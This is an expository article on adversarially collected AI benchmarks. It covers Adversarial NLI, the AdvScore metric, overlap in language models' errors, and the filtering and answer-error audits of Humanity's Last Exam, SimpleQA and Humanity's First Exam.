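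They also trained models only on SNLI, MNLI or SQuAD and tested them on Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA. About half of the models scored at chance on round 1 of Adversarial NLI. On rounds 2 and 3, almost all scored at chance except the largest DeBERTa models, and RoBERTa scored markedly below chance. AdversarialQA questions written against a stronger adversary were harder for models in general, and slightly harder still for the adversary itself.

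These results agree with the filtering experiment, but Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusions from them. Few such datasets exist, and only two of the 18 models, BERT and RoBERTa, had served as adversaries for them. Neither was among the strongest models, which had distorted the rankings most in the filtering experiment. Writing examples against a model also differs from filtering because validators can reject examples with doubtful labels before they enter the test. Phang and colleagues advise researchers to test many models on an adversarial dataset and never to judge its difficulty by the adversary's own score.

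### Mixed groups of adversary models

In defence, Kiela and colleagues point to the mixed group of adversary models. They admit that this group cannot cover future models, but they think current models together probably come close to the boundaries where the correct label changes. Examples near those boundaries should remain difficult for later models.

Their remark that models did not differ dramatically on Adversarial NLI is roughly true of models trained on every round, but BERT and RoBERTa differed by 13 points on a round that neither had trained on.

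The effect of using a mixed group of models also depends on the rule for keeping examples. If each attempt goes to one randomly chosen model, the test spreads the penalty over the group, but each example may still exploit a quirk of a single model. If an example must fool every model, examples that exploit only one model's quirks are dropped, but the share of wrong labels rises. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 examples are mislabelled and that two models disagree with all 20 labels. Each model also fails 100 correctly labelled examples, 40 of which are the same for both. Then 20 of the 120 examples that fool the first model are mislabelled, or a sixth, compared with 20 of the 60 that fool both, or a third.

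Phang and colleagues reach a similar view of filtering. They think that using a varied group of adversaries might reduce the penalty on any one of them and make rankings more stable, but would take much more computation. The filter would still favour disputed examples, because it did so with every adversary they tried, apart from small differences among the weakest.

### Scoring an example by who can answer it

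A test of whether a shared failure is real needs answers from people as well as models. AdvScore, which Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed, combines the two. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The test-takers here include both people and models. The chance of a correct answer is

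P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

where β is the test-taker's skill and θ the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. The third quantity, γ, is the question's discriminability, or how sharply the chance rises with skill. On an ambiguous question, such as one that asks for the capital of "Georgia" without saying whether it means the country or the US state, skill hardly helps and γ is close to zero.

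The score of a question is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

and has three parts:

- **μ**, the margin, is the chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does. "Skilled" means above average for that group.
- **δ** measures how widely the chances of a correct answer vary among the most expert people. Sung and colleagues intend it as a penalty for ambiguity.
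- **κ** rewards questions that separate strong from weak test-takers. Their definition involves an integral, which simplifies to κ = 1 − e^(−γ).

For example, suppose a question has θ = 1 and γ = 1. If skilled people average 1.5 in skill and skilled models average 0.5, their chances of success are 62% and 38%, and μ is 0.245. Two experts with skills of 2 and 3 would succeed 73% and 88% of the time. Each probability is 0.075 from the experts' average, so δ is 0.075. With κ at 0.63, the question scores 0.37. If the people and the models swapped skills and the experts stayed the same, it would score −0.37. If γ were only 0.1, people and models would each have about a 50% chance of success, and the score would be about 0.03.

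The last case shows a weakness in the formula. On an ambiguous question with γ near zero, all the experts have nearly the same chance of success, so δ is also near zero and the penalty for ambiguity barely applies. The score is low because the margin is small. The penalty is larger for clear questions that separate good experts from excellent ones, although it is meant for ambiguous questions.

Sung and colleagues scored four datasets using ten models released up to 2024:

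| Dataset | Margin (μ) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA, their own new set of 182 trivia questions | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe, the Quizbowl questions written to fool models | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2, claims to check against Wikipedia | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle, questions that need two facts | −0.12 | −0.21 |

A negative score means that skilled models did better than skilled people. Sung and colleagues also recalculated the scores for each year from 2020, using only the models available that year. TrickMe's score started highest but fell sharply, while the scores for FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022. Three of the four datasets had therefore lost much or all of their value as tests that are easy for people and hard for models.

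AdvQA declined least, and it provides some evidence that errors transfer to stronger models. Its question writers worked in 2023 with feedback from small systems, including DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, yet GPT-4 got some of their questions wrong. For example, when asked for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for, GPT-4 answered "Russia" instead of naming Vladimir Putin.

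The comparison between datasets is less reliable because different people answered each one. Teams of trivia experts supplied many of the human answers for AdvQA, whereas crowd workers answered Bamboogle. One Bamboogle question asks who directed the highest-grossing film, and the published human response is "No idea". Bamboogle's negative score may therefore reflect what its crowd workers knew as much as how far models had progressed. Models have also improved greatly since 2024, so AdvQA's positive score may no longer hold.

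### How often language models make the same mistakes

AdvScore measures the gap between people and models in general. Other research measures how much different models' errors overlap on ordinary tests, where nobody wrote the questions to fool a particular model. If the overlap is large, examples that fool one leading model should usually fool others.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

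Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more, even across different companies and architectures. This is a problem for mixed adversary groups, because the best current models are likely to be less varied than you would expect from the number of companies behind them.

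However, two models that agree on a wrong option may not share a blind spot. If the answer key is wrong, two strong models will both choose the correct option, and the leaderboard will record a shared error. Better models would do this more often than weak ones, which is the pattern Kim and colleagues found. A tempting wrong option could have the same effect. Their measure also covers only which answers two models give when both are wrong, not how often they fail the same question.

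*FinGREAT* (2026), a benchmark of financial documents, directly measures how often two models fail on the same examples. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate at classifying 483 passages. At least one of them misclassified 43, and both misclassified 27 of those, so each made 35 errors. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to share only two or three. On a test made only of the passages one model got wrong, the other would score 23%, although both score about 93% on the full set.

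Only two of the passages fooled all 44 models in the study, so some other model gave an accepted answer for at least 25 of the 27 shared errors. This is evidence against most of these labels being wrong, though a few of the 42 other models could have matched a wrong label by luck. *FinGREAT* leaves open whether the overlap comes from training data, the models' behaviour or ambiguous passages.

Overlap in errors between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on problems from the MATH-500 mathematics test. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model that uses only how often each pair errs together predicts 2.1%. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere between 3% and 8%, but the excess suggests that there is a small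 set of problems that all the models fail. These problems could reveal shared blind spots, but the set would also include problems with wrong answer keys or faulty automatic grading.

How much models' errors overlap varies with the task and the measure. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports moderate correlations, from 0.38 to 0.65, between models in which practical calculations they get right or wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The forecasting result is weaker evidence of a common flaw than it looks, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The errors of two perfect forecasters who gave identical probabilities would have a correlation of 1.

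Shared errors also limit the use of models as validators. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. In adversarial collection, a judge that shared the adversary model's error would mark the wrong answer as correct and reject the error the writer had found.

### How current models score on Adversarial NLI

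GPT-3's near-chance result on Adversarial NLI dates from 2020, and later models have done much better. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, none specially trained for the task, on the round 3 development set. The models did poorly with no worked examples in the prompt, improved sharply with one, and gained little after about ten. The larger models far outperformed a BERT model trained for the task, but none exceeded 70%. The best scores on some other NLI tests were between 80% and 90%.

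Models might score well on an old public dataset because they saw it during training. To check, Madaan and colleagues trained two models of their own and searched the training text for sequences of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also appear in the test examples. Almost every Adversarial NLI example contained at least one, probably because its passage came from a public source. The researchers found no convincing evidence that this overlap had raised the scores.

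Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six small and medium-sized open models on round 3. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Model | No worked examples | Best result with worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Phi-4 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5 | 51.9 |
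| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 50.4 |

The right-hand column makes the models look somewhat better than they are, since it reports the best of several prompt designs. Even without examples, the three larger models scored about 15 points above the 44.4% accuracy that RoBERTa reached after training on all three rounds. On AdversarialQA, the best word-overlap score was 68.5, not far below the 74% to 79% that people scored in the original study.

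In both papers, larger models in the same family did better on round 3. If the examples exploited only weaknesses specific to RoBERTa, or if most of the labels were wrong, size should have made little difference. So the examples still measure something that is difficult for models in general, years after RoBERTa became obsolete.

Some of the remaining errors may be disputes about labels. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI examples that the largest Llama model got wrong according to the official labels, and found every one open to interpretation. They did not repeat this for Adversarial NLI. The expert who recoded round 3 had doubts about up to a tenth of its labels, which could explain some of the missing 30 points but probably not most. Neither paper tested a leading commercial model, so their scores do not show how much of round 3 remains difficult for the strongest systems of 2026.

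## Expert questions kept only when leading models fail

Even in 2021, crowd workers writing without help fooled a well-trained question-answering model with fewer than 2% of their questions. As models improved, benchmark builders still required each question to defeat a running model, but they turned to writers with more specialised knowledge or more time.

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released the best-known benchmark of this kind, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. A few months earlier, OpenAI had used a related rule for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024).

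| | Adversarial NLI | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Crowd workers | Academics and other specialists | Trainers working for OpenAI |
| Models to beat | One at a time | All of a panel of four to six, with one exception allowed in multiple choice | At least one of four OpenAI models |
| What writers saw | The probability of each label | The models' answers | The models' answers |
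| Rounds | Three, each against a stronger model | One main collection, no retraining | One collection, no retraining |
| Check on the answer | Two or three validators chose a label themselves | Reviewers read the author's answer and solution, usually for a few minutes | A second trainer answered independently and had to agree |

Writers for the two newer tests could tell from an answer that a model had failed but not how close it came to succeeding, so they had less to guide their revisions. Nobody retrained the models on the questions, so a trick that worked at the start could keep working.

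### How a question got into Humanity's Last Exam

Each question had either a short exact answer or at least five options, and contributors submitted it with a full solution, their name and their institution. The organisers' software put each question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without images also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with the contributor's.

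A question with an exact answer was kept only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question was kept only if no more than one model got it right, because a model can pick the right option by luck. Elsewhere in the paper, Phan and colleagues describe the multiple-choice rule as an average score below random guessing. With four models and five options, a question that one model answered correctly would pass the first version of the rule but fail the second, because 25% is above the 20% expected from guessing.

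The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 (19%) produced questions that the models failed. The experts' success rate was roughly the same as in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, where the unverified error rate was about 17%, even though the experts faced a panel of much stronger models and the Adversarial NLI writers faced one model at a time.

Reviewers and organisers then selected the exam's questions from the 13,000. Phan and colleagues announced 3,000 questions at the January release. The number fell to 2,700 in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* and later to 2,500, as the organisers removed questions that had errors or that models could easily answer by searching the web.

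Contributors could revise a question after seeing the models' answers. If a model gave the right answer for bad reasons, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding answer options. This makes lucky guesses rarer. But the contributor decides whether the reasoning was bad, and can turn a model's success into a failure without making the question test anything new.

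### What reviewers checked

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews meant to improve it, and in the second round reviewers and organisers picked the best questions. First-round reviewers were asked to check that the answer was plausible, but could skip this check if they lacked the background or would need more than five minutes to solve the problem. The organisers estimated that a whole review would take three to five minutes.

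A reviewer could reject a question for being vague, subjective or easy to look up, but often had to trust the author about the answer. Checking a research problem can take days, compared with seconds for a pair of sentences in Adversarial NLI. Some failures had little to do with expertise. According to the instructions, models often get a question right once someone improves its mathematical notation or replaces an image with text.

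The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. The organisers judged quality, so a merely tricky question had little chance of a top prize. But a question submitted with a wrong answer could easily get past the models. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers and all of those passed the screen, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 survivors, or 16%.

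The exam also excluded many of the errors that Adversarial NLI was designed to collect. The second-round scale ran from 0 to 6, and a question needed a 5 to be suitable for the exam. "Easy questions models got wrong" scored 3. The first-round instructions were more lenient, allowing questions below graduate level if the models failed them, but the organisers mainly wanted questions that are hard for people too.

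### Whether the failures were blind spots

The models on the panel scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1) on the finished exam. Their scores were above zero partly because models' answers vary, so a model sometimes solves a question it failed during screening. Phan and colleagues left such questions in and warned that small differences near zero mean little.

Models outside the panel did about as badly. Grok 2 scored 3.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 6.6%. On the questions without images, DeepSeek-R1 reached 8.5% and o3-mini 13.4%, the highest score in the paper. The contributors had therefore found weaknesses that extended well beyond the panel.

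These shared failures are not necessarily blind spots. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Few people know this, and a benchmark author could have predicted that a language model might not know it either. The experts contributed specific questions with answers in more than a hundred subjects, which the benchmark's authors could not have written themselves.

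The exam also reflects the experts' own interests. Mathematics makes up 41% of it, compared with 9% for the humanities and social sciences together. This is partly because of the organisers' stated emphasis on difficult mathematics, and partly because the format excludes open-ended questions and requires answers that software can grade. No single person's style dominates. SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026) reports that the second most productive contributor, the computer scientist Tung Nguyen, wrote 73 of the 2,500 questions, about 3%.

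Some subjects fit the format badly. A sample question in Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) asks for Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology. Ancient writers disagree about who Jason's mother was, so the answer depends on which writer the reader follows.

### How many answers are wrong

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its software on the exam and noticed answers that looked wrong. In July 2025, it published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used an agent called Crow, together with independent experts, to compare the official answers with published research.

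FutureHouse estimated that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% (95% confidence interval ±3.7 points) of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Research supported about half, and about a fifth depended on interpretation. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models fail. It also released a smaller vetted set, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

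A conflict with the literature does not prove that an answer is wrong. Published papers contain mistakes, and the organisers accepted questions based on contributors' own unpublished experiments. Phan and colleagues defend this as a way to test knowledge that can't be found on the internet. But for some questions, it means only the author can confirm the answer.

In a revised version of their paper, Phan and colleagues report their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers after several of them had reviewed each question and its author had replied to objections. If one expert's dissent had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's 29%. A large part of the difference between the two reviews therefore seems to come from the rule for settling disagreements.

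Both rules have drawbacks. A lone dissenter may not know the relevant work, and Phan and colleagues mention cases where one reviewer knew a crucial fact, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. An author defending a question has a reason to keep it and may know more about the subject than the reviewers, who could give way even when they are right.

The organisers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the whole public exam. They audited 300 questions, removed or revised others with similar problems, and then audited another 300. Even this estimate is about four times the 3% to 4% of labels that an expert linguist first flagged in Adversarial NLI.

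### A corrected edition

In February 2026, a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published a more thorough revision, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covered all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, answer and solution, and several leading models attempted the question eight times. Internal experts then decided whether to accept it unchanged. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently repaired the questions that seemed fixable, and a final group chose or combined their corrections.

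The team accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. It could not settle the remaining 689, more than a quarter of the exam. More than 668 questions originally had correct answers, because many of the revisions changed only the author's solution, which does not affect a model's score.

Zhai and colleagues report scores for the text-only questions. The "edited questions" are those where they changed the question or the answer.

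| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Edited questions, original | Edited questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
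| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

In the table, Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the edited questions and 7.8 points overall, which implies that edited questions make up about 26% of the text-only exam. The gains of four of the other models imply the same share. By this estimate, edited questions accounted for about 35% of Gemini's recorded errors, so faulty questions were overrepresented among those it appeared to fail.

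The corrections raised every score but left the models in the same order, which suggests that the faulty questions barely distorted comparisons between them. The distortion could grow as scores rise and faulty questions account for more of the remaining errors.

The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Experts made the final decisions, but they had seen solutions from leading models, and the failure of several strong models could prompt them to recheck an answer. They were less likely to notice an error that the models shared with the author. Some experts may also have accepted a model's persuasive but wrong solution. Alibaba develops the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than its competitors.

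It can be hard to choose between an author's answer and an auditor's correction. One question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. It asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The author answered "less than 1", because computer chips carry out the two calculations in slightly different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who has measured the rate on real hardware could reasonably defend the original answer.

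In one of the clearer cases, the question described a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The question's author had located the damage in the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem, but the corrected answer is the midbrain, which contains that nerve's nucleus.

Among the questions that did not pass the first stage, expert reviewers remained uncertain about roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers in physics, engineering, the humanities and social sciences. They could usually decide in mathematics and biology, where they judged more than a third of the answers wrong. Zhai and colleagues limited their repairs to mathematics and the sciences, including computing, because they could check corrections more reliably there.

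### What the rising scores mean

Scores on the exam rose quickly. In the tests Phan and colleagues ran for their paper, the highest score on the text-only questions was o3-mini's 13.4%. By 12 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%, according to Live Science.

On 22 September 2026, the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 80.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon with 71.3%. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. In the Alibaba revision, correcting faulty questions raised the same models' scores by about 8 to 12 points, and the questions selected for HLE-Diamond may also be easier or harder than the rest.

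Errors in the official answers cannot by themselves explain the rise from 13% to 48%, since they usually lower the score of a model that reasons correctly. If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong, a model that is always right would score only about 85%. A score well above that on the original exam would suggest that the model had learned the official answers, including the errors, or that the experts had overestimated the number of errors. The questions have been public since January 2025, so models may have seen them in training, and the organisers keep a private set to check for this.

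The same limit applies to people. Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with experts disputing 15% of the answers.

Faulty questions also exaggerated the models' overconfidence. Phan and colleagues asked each model how confident it was and found that all of them were far too sure of wrong answers. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is ideal, ranged from 73 to 89. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues edited, GPT-5.2's mismatch fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections, because some of its apparent overconfidence had been justified confidence in a correct answer.

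### SimpleQA and its writers' favourite topics

SimpleQA avoids some of these problems by asking for facts that almost anyone can look up. A trainer wrote a question with one short answer, then saw responses from four OpenAI models. If none was wrong, the trainer had to write another question. A second trainer then answered the question independently, and OpenAI kept it only if the two answers matched.

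GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% on the finished test. The trainers had not tried to fool Claude, so its low score suggests that models from different companies shared many of the same gaps in knowledge.

Requiring only one failure in four lets through a smaller share of wrong answers than requiring every model to fail. An independent second answer is also a stronger check than a brief reading of the author's solution. Even so, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) found incorrect answers in the set. A second answer can miss an error when both people rely on the same mistaken web page.

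*SimpleQA Verified* also found repeated questions and too many on certain topics, which is predictable when writers choose their own questions. A writer who discovers that models are unreliable on the founding dates of small towns, for example, can write dozens of questions from a single list. Each would expose a real error, but together they would give that subject far more weight than most users would.

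The revised test has 1,000 questions, less than a quarter of the original number. The revision also removed repetition and balanced the topics, so the share of questions removed is not an error rate.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes another factual test, FACTS Parametric, which separates the choice of topics from the search for failures. It starts with questions that reflect the interests of many users, then keeps those that models find difficult. Wikipedia must support every answer. This design reduces the influence of individual writers, but the final mix still depends on which questions the models failed, and the test cannot include facts that Wikipedia lacks.

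### Easy questions that current models still miss

In November 2026, Google DeepMind returned to questions that ordinary people can answer. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) began with popular social media posts about elementary mistakes by new models and expanded them into 500 pilot prompts. They used these prompts to define 23 basic abilities, such as counting objects or following a rule about what not to write, and then wrote new questions for each ability. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

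Five models answered each question four times: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A question was kept if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This is a much weaker filter than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. A question that every model answered correctly 97% of the time would still pass nearly half the time.

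The questions also had to be simple to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising when a leading model failed. Requiring surprise reintroduces the authors' assumptions, because it selects failures that people find absurd and leaves out those that seem understandable, even if they are more common or more harmful. Starting with popular posts has a similar effect, although it draws on mistakes noticed by far more people than any research team could hire.

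The finished exam contains 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on each of four attempts, the same five passed an average of 85.8% of the groups.

If errors were spread evenly and at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right in only about 61% of the groups. The much higher observed figure suggests that errors cluster in a minority of groups, where the models have a recurring weakness. Yet the top five models could find the right answers in every group when given four attempts, so they were able to answer correctly but did so unreliably.

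Kelly and colleagues classify 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped less with these than with text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image, so the number of images alone doesn't explain the share of visual errors. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%.

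These results suggest that adversarial collection can still find errors in leading models that ordinary people can recognise, although the strongest models now make them only intermittently. Experts are more likely to find questions that a model fails every time, but few people can check the answers to those questions.

Google DeepMind is also asking the public for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Its contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, runs until 15 December 2026 and offers $50,000 worth of merchandise. According to Rojas, winning entries should help shape later versions of the exam. Sorting the entries by the 23 predefined abilities would show how many fall outside them, and so directly test whether outsiders find kinds of error that the benchmark's creators missed.
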